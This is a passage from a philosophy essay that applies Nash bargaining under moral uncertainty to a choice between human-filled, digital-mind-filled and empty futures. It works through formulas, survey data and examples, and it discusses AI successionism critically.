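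Shiller's own attitude to an empty future is less clear. He accepts an argument that it isn't inherently bad for humanity to end sooner rather than later, and he leaves open why we owe anything to future generations. The reason may be that we should create as many very happy people as possible, in which case an empty future would be very bad. But it may only be that whoever exists should be as well off as possible. On that reading, his view is existence-indifferent, like Ines's, but favours digital minds rather than humans. Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which Shiller compares with his own, is similar. It requires parents to choose, of the children they could have, the one with the best expected life, but it doesn't require anyone to have children.

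### Worthy successors and their critics

Others would hand over the future for the sake of intelligence or capability. Dan Faggella speaks of a "worthy successor", and his podcast, The Trajectory, has a series that discusses which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. Samuel's *Inside the movement of AI successionists* describes an invitation-only symposium where speakers argued for deliberately building an AI that could replace humanity. Moorhouse treats Faggella's idea as one version of the view that a great future must differ radically from the present in its values, and perhaps in its inhabitants.

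Arguments for such a successor often appeal to evolution. Humans descend from much less intelligent creatures, and on this view it would be parochial to insist that the process stop with us. According to AI Frontiers, the computer scientist Rich Sutton said human extinction would be acceptable if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. The obvious reply is that a trend in evolution doesn't show that its next product will be better in any sense that matters. AI Frontiers calls the position a form of "might makes right". Faggella's requirement that a successor be "worthy" partly meets this objection, but people still need to agree on what would make it worthy.

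Neither the worthy-successor view nor the humanity-forever view, as usually stated, is indifferent to whether a future exists. The first requires that a worthy successor exist, and the second a future with someone in it, guided by human values. Moorhouse notes that people who hold either view want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI. By Torres's test, this doesn't prove that they care whether a future exists, because an equivalence theorist would want to prevent those catastrophes too.

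The strongest published criticism of these ideas targets utilitarians, not Faggella's camp. A September 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers claims that a large fraction of the people who develop AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, and that this endangers humanity. It lists personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, but argues that nobody can control the outcome precisely, so utilitarians who had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of astronomical wellbeing might gamble with survival. This is a reasonable inference from total utilitarianism, but ties to a movement are weak evidence of what someone would do. Many people sympathetic to utilitarianism also give weight to other moral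 views, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves favour a compromise that keeps resources for humans.

The essay recommends an alternative called Eigenism, on which people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. That supports favouring humans today. Its implications for the distant future are less clear, because everyone then, human or digital, is only faintly connected to us. Faint concern wouldn't weaken an Eigenist delegate in a Nash bargain, but the delegate's n depends on whether people who might never exist count as connected to us at all, which the essay doesn't settle.

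### Views that really are indifferent

Equivalence theorists are the clearest examples of people who are indifferent to whether a future exists. Torres includes Narveson among them, and also cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to extinction. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns infers that allowing extinction wouldn't be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive now. These views explain why an empty future might be no loss, but not why anyone should prefer humans to digital minds.

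An argument by Nicholas Agar, which Shulman and Bostrom discuss, could supply the missing preference. Humans have a reason not to create beings who can benefit enormously from resources, because once those beings exist, their moral claims may be so strong that humans would have to give up nearly everything. Someone who combined this argument with Narveson's slogan would be indifferent to a peaceful extinction but still object to digital minds. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the objection covers only people who will exist whatever we choose. If the humans who would lose out belong to a later generation, our choice will probably change which of them are born, so the duty not to harm them no longer applies. The combination therefore gives Ines a reason to protect her contemporaries but little reason to prefer that humans fill the distant future. The human-preferring delegate still needs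 a further premise, such as the condition borrowed from Frick.

### How much is a human future worth to the total view?

The total view's delegate gives the empty future a value of 0 and the digital-filled future a value of 1. Call the value of the human-filled future on this scale *a*. Because this delegate counts only wellbeing,

a = total wellbeing in the human-filled future ÷ total wellbeing in the digital-filled future.

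If both populations have the same resources and digital minds get k times as much wellbeing from them, then a = 1/k. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to think k could be very large.

Digital minds may need little energy. In one hypothetical example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year. The same energy supports 120 months of digital life or one month of human life, so if each month is equally good, a is 1/120, or about 0.008. The example shows how quickly a falls as digital minds need less energy.

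Copying has a less direct effect. Anyone with the hardware could duplicate a digital mind almost immediately, whereas humans take nine months to produce a helpless baby. Digital minds could therefore fill the available space sooner, though humans might also fill it over millions of years. Copying also makes it easy to delete an old mind and replace it with a newer one. If early death is bad in itself, a population with rapid turnover contains less good than its size suggests.

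Digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. But until speeds approach the limits of the technology, running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware. On the total view, one mind at double speed is about as good as two copies at normal speed, so speed adds little to k. Speed matters more to someone who gives priority to those who already exist, because the extra years could go to an existing mind.

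Digital minds might also have better experiences. Human pleasure evolved to serve reproduction, so hunger, boredom and tolerance limit it. Designers could remove these limits from a digital mind, whereas changing a human brain that much might be expensive or destroy the person's identity. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively, that digital pleasures could also be far more intense. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and no single meal or mating matters as much, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineered mind need not have that imbalance. If digital life were ten times as happy per month as well as 120 times as cheap, k would be 1,200 and a would fall below 0.001.

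Other theories of wellbeing give similar results. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, designers could create minds whose only wish is that someone press a certain red button at least once. Theories that value knowledge, friendship or moral virtue would also favour minds that could have more of these goods. It would be a coincidence if brains of exactly human size produced wellbeing most efficiently.

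All of this assumes that digital minds have wellbeing and that it is positive. Consciousness may not be necessary for wellbeing. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an AI might have morally important desires without having any experiences. If getting what one wants is a benefit, and anything that can be benefited deserves some concern, such an AI would matter morally. Mogensen doesn't quite accept this argument, because he thinks the desires that matter probably involve emotions, but he considers it an open question whether emotions must be conscious. He gives the example of a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles per hour and who notices only afterwards that he was terrified. That driver is normally conscious, though, so the example gives only limited support to the idea that a being that is never conscious could have emotions.

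Because the delegate uses expected values, uncertainty about welfare affects the value of a. In the table, k = 120 and "digital-filled" means a future full of AIs, whether or not they have moral status. The calculations are new.

| What the delegate believes about the AIs | Expected wellbeing, as a multiple of the human-filled future's | a |
|---|---|---|
| They certainly have good lives | 120 | 0.008 |
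| 5% chance of good lives, otherwise no welfare | 6 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 120 chance of good lives, otherwise no welfare | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% chance of good lives, otherwise no welfare | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% chance of good lives, 40% chance of equally bad ones | 24 | 0.04 |
| 50% chance of good lives, 50% chance of equally bad ones | 0 | undefined |

Only extreme scepticism about AI consciousness changes the ranking of the total view's delegate, because even a small chance of an enormous benefit has a large expected value. The total view prefers the human-filled future when a is above 1. The scale assumes that the digital-filled future is better than the empty one, so it doesn't work if the AIs' expected wellbeing is zero or less. The total view would then rank the human-filled future first, as the human-preferring view does, and the two delegates would have much less to bargain about.

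### What surveys have asked

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median answer to "How likely is it that digital minds will ever be created?" was 73%. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system with subjective experience, and counted only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly equal to a human's.

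Participants then had to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long digital minds' collective capacity for welfare would take to match that of various numbers of humans. The median estimate was five years for a billion humans and ten years for a trillion. A trillion is about 125 times the present population, so if digital minds used that capacity as well as people do, and the number of humans stayed the same, a would again be about 0.008. But digital minds with a capacity for welfare could also suffer. Another item began "The collective digital mind welfare will (in expectation) be on net", with seven possible answers from strongly negative to strongly positive. Of the 52 who responded, 20% chose a negative answer, and the median answer was one step above neutral.

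Participants were more doubtful about individual minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Their median estimate was that such minds would account for 7.5% of digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. This is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's view, since vast numbers of ordinary minds that need few resources would also bring the value of a close to 0, and ten years is a short time. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They point to a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and the US public gave the same median date, 2050, for a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist. These forecasts don't show how much either group would value such systems.

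Effective altruists have answered a question closer to Ines's problem. One edition of the *EA Survey* asked them whether "most expected value in the future comes from digital minds' experiences" or those of other nonbiological beings. Among respondents, 27% agreed and 43% disagreed. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that agreement had risen slightly since 2022. The answers don't show why people disagreed. They might think AIs will never be conscious, expect humans to remain in charge, or value human lives more.

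AI Frontiers relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than us, and one in twenty because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. These estimates are not based on a survey. Even if they are accurate, they describe people who welcome a future full of AIs, and don't show how those people would feel if nobody came after us.

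Respondents in these surveys never compared a filled future with an empty one, so the results can't show how common existence-indifference is. Researchers could describe a painless, voluntary end to humanity with no successors, and ask whether it would be better or worse than a future filled with humans, and than one filled with digital minds. A follow-up question about gambles between the two filled futures would give an estimate of n for respondents who prefer humans to digital minds.

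## Does indifference to an empty future make a view a hard bargainer?

To work out what her two delegates would agree on, Ines needs values for n and a, and a fallback, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose the fallback is an empty future. Other fallbacks lead to other bargains, but a delegate's attitude to the empty future matters most directly with this one. The calculations below are new, but they use the weighted version of Nash's formula from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt.

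| Future | Value to the total view | Value to the human-preferring view |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-filled | 1 | 0 |
| Human-filled | a | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | n |

The delegates disagree only if a is below 1, and both can gain from an agreement only if n is below 1. Within those limits, both prefer a human-filled future to an empty one, so they have no reason to agree to any chance of an empty future. They are bargaining over x, which can be read as the share of the future that goes to humans or as the probability that humans get all of it. The probability is the safer reading. If a delegate wants only humans to exist, its expected utility always rises linearly with that probability, but its utility might not rise linearly with the human share, because it might think a future divided equally between humans and digital minds is nearly as bad as a wholly digital one.

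### Deriving the agreement

With probability x the future is human-filled, and otherwise it is digital-filled. The human-preferring delegate's utility is therefore x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x. The total view's is x × a + (1 − x) × 1, which simplifies to 1 − (1 − a)x. Subtracting the fallback values, n and 0, gives the two gains. If the human-preferring view has credence p, the Nash solution is the x that makes

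(x − n)^p × (1 − (1 − a)x)^(1 − p)

as large as possible.

Raising x slightly increases the first gain and reduces the second. Because the product responds to proportional changes, it peaks where the proportional increase in one gain, weighted by credence, equals the weighted proportional decrease in the other:

p / (x − n) = (1 − p)(1 − a) / (1 − (1 − a)x)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in x gives

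**x = p/(1 − a) + (1 − p)n**

If this is below 0, humans get nothing, and if it is above 1, they get everything. The product has a single peak and falls on both sides of it, so when the peak is outside the range from 0 to 1, the best available option is the nearest endpoint.

The formula places the agreement a fraction p of the way from the human-preferring delegate's break-even point to the total view's. The human-preferring delegate would gain nothing from agreeing at x = n, and the total view would gain nothing at x = 1/(1 − a), which is 2 when a = 0.5. Humans can't have 200% of the future, but the figure shows how far the total view is from preferring failed talks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a general result for two options that gives the same answer without calculus. One extends the line of possible agreements until each side breaks even, divides it according to the credences,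 and takes the nearest available agreement.

### What it costs to dread an empty future

Suppose Ines has a credence of 0.2 in the human-preferring view and, on the total view, a human-filled future is half as good as a digital-filled one. Then x = 0.4 + 0.8n.

| n | Human share | Human-preferring view's gain | Total view's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.9 |
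| 0 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At n = −1, the human-preferring delegate considers going from a digital-filled future to an empty one as bad as going from a human-filled future to a digital one. A wholly digital future already gives it a gain of 1, half the maximum. Giving humans the first tenth of the future would raise that gain by 10% and cut the total view's by 5%. But the total view has four times the credence, so the 5% cut counts for more. The formula puts x at −40%, and since a share can't be negative, humans get nothing. The same is true for any n of −0.5 or below.

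At n = −0.25, a wholly digital future gives the delegate a gain of only 0.25, so giving humans the first tenth of the future raises that gain by 40%. This outweighs a 5% loss to the total view, even though the delegate has only a quarter of the total view's weight. The human share settles at 20%, which equals the delegate's credence. In general, the share equals the credence when n = −pa/((1 − p)(1 − a)). The delegate can therefore think an empty future somewhat worse than a digital one and still get a share at least as large as its credence.

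At n = 0, a wholly digital future is no better for the delegate than failure. The delegate's gain would be zero, which would make the product zero however well the total view did. Humans must therefore get some of the future, and they get 40%, twice Ines's credence in the delegate's view. At n = 0.5, the delegate prefers an empty future to one in which humans get less than half. Only the other half is left to bargain over, and the delegate wins three-fifths of it for humans. From n = 0.75 upwards, humans get the entire future, although Ines has four times as much credence in the view that would prefer digital minds.

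Indifference therefore helps a delegate in bargaining, but how much depends on which future it considers about as good as an empty one. A delegate who sees no difference between an empty future and a digital one (n = 0) gets a share equal to twice its credence. A delegate who sees almost no difference between an empty future and a human one (n just below 1) gets everything, even though it hardly benefits from agreement. If a delegate dreads an empty future, its share shrinks as that dread grows, because even a poor agreement saves it from something worse.

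This pattern also holds beyond Nash's formula. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) shows that, under the best-known bargaining solutions, a party gets more when its fallback improves while the possible agreements and the other parties' fallbacks stay the same.

### How much the total view minds a human future

The human-preferring delegate's share also depends on how much its opponent, the total view, values a human-filled future. At n = 0 the formula reduces to x = p/(1 − a), so the human share rises with a. The next table keeps the credence at 0.2 and varies n and a. The lowest value of a, 1/120, comes from Shulman and Bostrom's example of digital minds that need far less energy than humans.

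| n | Human share if a = 1/120 | if a = 0.5 | if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| −0.25 | 0.2% | 20% | 80% |
| 0 | 20.2% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60.2% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |

At a = 0.8 and n = 0, humans get the whole future. The total view loses only a fifth of its possible gain by conceding everything, while every extra share makes a large difference to the human-preferring delegate. The total view concedes more the closer it comes to sharing its opponent's preference for humans, because it has less to lose by conceding. It ends up with 0.8 out of a possible 1, the same as at a = 0.5, where it concedes only 40% of the future.

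As a approaches 0, a human-filled future becomes barely better than an empty one on the total view. If n is also 0, each delegate considers the other's favourite future no better than failure, as in Jane's choice between deworming and soup kitchens, so the share falls to the delegate's credence.

The value of n therefore matters most to people who think digital minds would use resources far more efficiently than humans. At a = 1/120, the human-preferring view gets more than its credence whenever n is above about −0.002, so in practice it has an advantage if it prefers an empty future to a digital one and a disadvantage if it prefers the digital one. The advantage can still be large, since at n = 0.5 the view's delegate gets three times its credence.

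### Can a tiny credence decide everything?

A view may seem too powerful if it has 20% credence but takes the whole future. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the general worry under the name "fanaticism". In their example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient, but because about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, she spends nearly all her time, money and energy trying to relieve their suffering.

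They aren't sure that fanaticism is always a mistake. Someone almost certain of consequentialism might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good because she has a lingering suspicion that killing is absolutely wrong. They also think it's unclear whether a decision theory can avoid fanaticism without unreasonable drawbacks. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids it will be too timid, rejecting even vastly larger gains if the chance of getting them is slightly lower.

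To see whether bargaining can be fanatical, they ask when the Nash solution selects the favourite option of a view with very low credence, if its rival's favourite is the only other pure option. The ratio of the low credence to the high one must exceed the product of two fractions. The first is the loss to the high-credence view from accepting its rival's favourite instead of its own, divided by what it would still gain over the fallback. The second is the low-credence view's gain over the fallback from its own favourite, divided by how much it prefers that option to its rival's favourite. For Ines's delegates, the condition becomes

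p/(1 − p) > ((1 − a)/a) × (1 − n)

With a credence of 0.2, the left side is 0.25. The right side is also 0.25 when a = 0.5 and n = 0.75, and again when a = 0.8 and n = 0. These are the points in the tables at which humans first get everything. (The published condition has a strict inequality, but when the two sides are equal the product peaks at exactly x = 1, so the low-credence view still gets its favourite.)

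At 1% credence, the requirements are much stricter. With a = 0.5, humans get everything only if n is at least about 0.99, and with a = 1/120, only if n is above 0.9999. If n = 0, a must be at least 0.99. A view with a tiny credence therefore gets everything only if one of the delegates is nearly indifferent to the outcome of the bargaining.

However, it can win a large share much more easily. With a = 0.5 and n = 0.5, a delegate with 1% credence gets 51.5% of the future. With a credence of one in a million, it would still get just over 50%. As p shrinks towards zero, x approaches n rather than zero, because the delegate never accepts less than n. If Ines then dropped the view, the total view would decide alone and the human share would fall from half to nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this second route to fanaticism in general terms. If a low-credence view much prefers the fallback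 to its rival's favourite, the options closest to that favourite are ruled out before the credences are considered.

This complicates the claim by Kaczmarek and colleagues that bargaining protects against fanaticism. They are right that a delegate can't win by exaggerating the stakes. But because everyone must consent, each delegate has a veto, however small its credence, and a delegate with a good enough fallback can extract concessions from its rivals in return for its consent. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a different fallback in their own theory, so this result doesn't apply to it.

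Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that Nash bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, though not immune. They acknowledge that nobody should be surprised when a view in a very weak bargaining position loses, but say this won't reassure anyone who objects to the result. Ines, for example, can understand why a view she almost rejects gets half the future and still think she has made a mistake.

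### Winning a lot without refusing much

A "hard bargainer" can be someone who comes away with a lot or someone who turns offers down. The two often go together in human negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) gives two examples in which a man gains by making it believable that he will refuse. In one, a man knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. In the other, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then only take $16,000 or leave it.

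The human-preferring delegate at n = 0 is a hard bargainer only in the first sense. With a = 0.5 it wins twice its credence, yet it would accept a 1% chance of a human-filled future rather than let the talks fail. It makes no threats and never needs to bind itself. When n is above 0, it also rejects any offer below n. At n = 0.5, for instance, it turns down a 49% chance and ends up with 80%. It loses all reason to bargain only when n reaches 1, where the formula for x no longer applies.

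If the fallback is an empty future, the total view's delegate would accept any division of the future, including one that gave humans everything, as long as a is above 0. This delegate is even easier to satisfy than the other one, and gets a smaller share as a result.

### Moral views have no nerve or patience

One might object that a comfortable fallback helps human negotiators because it lets them wait calmly, bluff, or walk away. A moral theory can do none of these things, so it is hard to see why a comfortable fallback should strengthen its bargaining position.

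Negotiating skill doesn't affect the result of Nash's formula. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that economists used to think the result of a negotiation depended on a vague "bargaining ability". In Nash's model, by contrast, nothing about the parties' psychology matters except their preferences. Nash assumed that they are equally skilled and know each other's tastes, which leaves no room for bluffing. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, even applies the formula to agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but may still benefit from acting on the same compromise.

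Patience does matter in some later models, in which the parties take turns making offers. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons such parties might want to settle: dislike of waiting and fear that the talks will break down. As these pressures become very small, both models lead to a version of the Nash solution. In the first model, the more patient party gets a larger share. If two parties are dividing a sum of money and one discounts the future at twice the other's rate, the impatient one gets a third. Moral views have no impatience to settle, so this model fits them poorly. The second model requires only a risk of breakdown and preferences about what would happen after it.

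The second model also shows that a fallback can matter even when neither side is bold. Suppose Ines's delegates have equal weight, a = 0.5 and n = −0.5, and each refusal brings a 10% chance that the talks collapse and the future is empty. When the human-preferring delegate makes the offer, it can ask for a human share of about 82%, because refusing would leave the total view no better off. When the total view makes the offer, it must concede a human share of about 68%. If the risk of collapse falls to 1%, the two figures are about 76% and 74%, and they approach 75% as the risk shrinks further, as the formula predicts. At n = −1 they would approach 50% instead, only because a collapse would be worse for the human-preferring delegate.

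This supports equal weights for the two sides, not weights equal to Ines's credences. One could try to obtain her weights by sending one delegate for the human-preferring view and four identical delegates for the total view, since the product of their five gains peaks at the same x as before. But turn-taking models lose much of their predictive power when there are more than two parties. Binmore and colleagues describe a game by Avner Shaked with three sufficiently patient players, in which any division of the prize can be an equilibrium. The credences in the formula therefore come from a judgement about how much influence each view should have, not from a theory of how delegates would behave.

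Even a player's toughness can depend on their position in the bargain. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and greater toughness always increases the risk of breakdown. Two similar players end up with equal shares, while a player who is more averse to risk gets less.

Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, explain the link with a measure that Aumann and Kurz introduced in 1977. A person's fear of ruin is how much worse off they would be if they lost everything, divided by how much they would benefit from a little more. Someone with a high fear of ruin won't risk what they have for a small improvement. When two people divide a prize and get nothing if they fail to agree, the Nash solution is the division at which their fears of ruin are equal. Burgos, Grant and Kajii, in *Bargaining and boldness*, use the opposite measure, boldness,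 which is a bargainer's willingness to risk disagreement for a marginal improvement. They find that bargainers with smooth preferences end up equally bold as the risk of breakdown approaches zero.

Ines can calculate her delegates' boldness from their utilities. In the first table, they settle on a 40% human share when n = 0. There, the human-preferring delegate would accept up to a 2.4% risk of an empty future to gain one more percentage point for humans, while the total view's delegate would accept only about 0.6% to win a point back. The human-preferring delegate is roughly four times as bold, which offsets its opponent's fourfold advantage in credence, so neither can push the other further. If n were −1, the human-preferring delegate would accept only a 0.7% risk at a 40% share, so it would have to settle for a smaller share.

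Because n comes from choices between gambles, however, a delegate's caution does affect its share, and can raise or lower it. Suppose two delegates both rank the human-filled future first and the digital-filled one last, but one is more cautious. That delegate is more willing to settle for the middle option, the empty future, so its n is higher, say 0.7 instead of 0.5. In the first table's bargain, this raises its share from 80% to 96%. If both delegates instead rank the empty future last, the middle option is the digital-filled future, and caution makes that more attractive. The cautious delegate's n might then be −0.5 instead of −0.25, which would reduce its share from 20% to nothing. Foncel and Treich's finding that fear is a disadvantage applies to this second pair, for whom failure to agree is the worst outcome. For the first pair, the worst outcome is a digital-filled future, which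 an agreement might produce, so the total view has to offer the more cautious delegate better odds.

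## What should count as the outcome if the views fail to agree?

So far we have assumed that the future will be empty if Ines's delegates fail to agree. She doesn't have to assume this, because the delegates exist only in her head, and if they deadlock she still has to write her will. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the fallback outcome and try to keep their results independent of the choice. The choice can change an existence-indifferent view's share of the future by a factor of four.

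To compare the candidates, keep p = 0.2 and a = 0.5. Let d₁ be the value of the fallback to the human-preferring view and d₂ its value to the total view. The human-preferring delegate breaks even at x = d₁, and the total view's delegate breaks even at x = 2 × (1 − d₂). The agreement lies a fifth of the way from the first point to the second, so

**x = 0.8 × d₁ + 0.4 × (1 − d₂)**

The table applies this to each candidate for three values of n, with the empty future in the last row for comparison. All calculations in this section are new unless the text credits a source.

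| Fallback | d₁ | d₂ | Human share if n = −0.25 | if n = 0 | if n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each view's worst point on the Pareto frontier | 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Each view's worst point among all options | 0, or n if n is negative | 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Random dictator | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Each view spends its own share | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Outside default (20% human-filled, 50% digital-filled, 30% empty) | 0.2 + 0.3n | 0.6 | 26% | 32% | 44% |
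| Empty future | n | 0 | 20% | 40% | 80% |

### The worst that could happen to each view

The first two candidates give every delegate its lowest utility, either among the options on the Pareto frontier or among all options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the anti-utopia point. It need not be a possible outcome. At n = 0.5, for example, the version that covers all options gives the human-preferring delegate the utility of a digital-filled future and the total view's delegate the utility of an empty one, and Ines can't bring about both futures.

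This version removes part of the advantage that the human-preferring delegate gained from indifference. At n = 0.5, the delegate's fallback is now the digital-filled future, so it wins 40% for humans instead of 80%. A delegate at n = 0 also wins 40%. The change does not have this levelling effect on a delegate that dreads an empty future, because the empty future is then the worst option for both that delegate and the total view.

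It matters whether we consider all options or only those on the frontier, because the empty future is off the frontier whenever n is below 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example of what can go wrong if such an option affects the fallback. Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient animals or only that of humans. The four proposals score as follows.

| Proposal | All-species view | Humans-only view |
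|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, since both views rank them below the cash transfers. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views. Without the rat proposal, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with a product of (15 − 10) × 9 = 45. With the rat proposal, the all-species view's worst score drops to −50. Cash then wins with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. So a proposal that Abdullah would reject anyway changes which of the others he should accept. In a footnote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give this kind of problem as a reason to look for the worst point only on the frontier.

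For Ines, the empty future has the same role as the rat experiments. Including it when she sets the fallback raises the human share at n = 0 from 20% to 40%.

The argument for ignoring the empty future is good but not decisive. Suppose a = 0.99, so that the total view values a human-filled future almost as much as a digital-filled one. Its delegate could concede the whole future and lose only 1% of what it would lose from extinction. The frontier version still gives humans just 20%, because the calculation leaves out how close in value the two filled futures are. Including the empty future gives humans everything at n = 0, which seems the better answer when the total view loses so little by conceding.

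The frontier version is also unstable around n = 1, where a tiny change in a delegate's opinion of extinction can roughly double the share it wins for humans. If the delegate thinks an empty future is very slightly better than a human-filled one, perhaps because any human future would contain some misery, the empty future joins the frontier. The total view's worst point on the frontier then drops from 0.5 to 0, and the human share rises from 20% to about 40%.

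### Letting chance decide who decides

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's random dictator is a lottery that picks one delegate to choose alone, with a probability equal to the credence in that delegate's view. If Ines's talks fail, there is a 20% chance that the human-preferring delegate picks a human-filled future and an 80% chance that the total view's delegate picks a digital-filled one. The lottery is worth 0.2 to the first delegate and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 to the second.

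The delegates can often do better than such a lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Someone can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or do nothing, which leaves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries alive. Peter Singer's view counts a canary's life as equal to a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, in the example, counts it as a quarter as valuable. With equal credence in each view, a lottery between the two rescues has an expected value of 15 for Singer's delegate and 7.5 for Kagan's. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, so both delegates prefer it.

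Ines's delegates have no such compromise. The lottery is already on the Pareto frontier, so any change that raises one delegate's expected utility lowers the other's. For any n below 1, they end up with the lottery or something both find just as good.

The method breaks down at n = 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention in another footnote that the random dictator is undefined when a view ranks two or more options equal first, unless the other views are also indifferent between them, but they set the problem aside. An exact tie would be a coincidence for most moral views, whereas a "humans or nothing" view by its nature ranks a human-filled future and an empty one equal first. If its delegate won the lottery, the view would give the delegate no basis for choosing between these futures, which differ greatly in value on the total view.

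Suppose the delegate would choose emptiness. The lottery is still worth 0.2 to it, because it has a 20% chance of getting a favourite and an 80% chance of a digital-filled future, which it values at 0. But the total view now gets nothing if it loses the draw:

d₂ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

This is down from 0.9, and the human share becomes

x = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24

So humans get 24% instead of 20%. If the delegate would toss a coin between its favourites, d₂ is 0.85 and humans get 22%.

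The bonus here is four percentage points, but in general it is p²a/(1 − a), so it grows with the square of the credence p. If Ines's credence in the humans-or-nothing view were 0.5, breaking the tie towards emptiness would raise the human share from 50% to 75%. The bonus almost vanishes when digital minds are far more efficient than humans, because on the total view an empty future is then hardly worse than a human one. At a = 1/120 and p = 0.2, it is about 0.03 percentage points.

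One could fix the definition by requiring a delegate to break ties in whatever way the other delegates prefer. The humans-or-nothing delegate loses nothing by its own standards under this rule, and the share returns to 20%. But it has no reason to adopt the rule voluntarily, because it gets more for humans if the total view expects the worst outcome when they fail to agree.

### Giving each view its own share

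In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd starts from a market instead of a lottery. Each moral view's delegate owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view, and can spend it freely or make contracts with the other delegates. If no contract appeals to all of them, each delegate spends their own share. Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd, use the same fallback in their theory. In Ines's case, this means that the human-preferring delegate spends a fifth of the resources on a human future, and the total view's delegate spends the rest on digital minds.

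Lloyd objects to choosing a fallback simply because it produces attractive answers. He derives his own from the idea that, in fairness, each view is entitled to its portion and can't lose it without agreeing. One could reply that this assumes an answer to whether a view with 20% credence should control 20% of the resources, which is a large part of what a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to settle. Looking at real markets doesn't settle it either. In Lloyd's example, someone who knows embarrassing facts about an acquaintance may sell a promise of silence. The acquaintance has to pay for that silence because the law already gives the gossip a right to talk.

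Still, this fallback suits Ines in two ways. A view with a credence of one in a million gets about a millionth of the future, whereas such a view got half of it under a comfortable fallback earlier. The delegates also don't need a value for n, provided they agree that a human-filled future is better than an empty one. Lloyd's version doesn't even need numerical utilities, because it replaces the Nash solution with a rule he calls Position Maximin. This rule considers only the efficient agreements that everyone would accept. An agreement's score for a party is the fraction of these agreements that the party likes no better, and the rule picks the agreement whose lowest score is highest.

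Owning a share of the money is worth the same as having that percentage chance of all of it only if utility is linear in money. Lloyd's example is a donor with 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The health view's delegate is risk-averse and would accept a guaranteed 36% of the money in place of a 60% chance of all of it. With the random dictator as fallback, this delegate settles for only half the money, but if each view owns its share, the delegate keeps 60%. Lloyd sees no reason why a view should lose influence because it is risk-averse.

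Ines's human-preferring delegate could have the opposite problem if it dislikes divided futures. Suppose it would trade a guaranteed fifth of the future for as little as a 4% chance of all of it. The total view would accept up to a 20% chance of a human-filled future to avoid the division, so any chance between 4% and 20% is acceptable to both. Position Maximin selects the midpoint, 12%, as does the unweighted Nash solution that Kaczmarek and colleagues use. The delegate would have kept its 20% chance under the random dictator.

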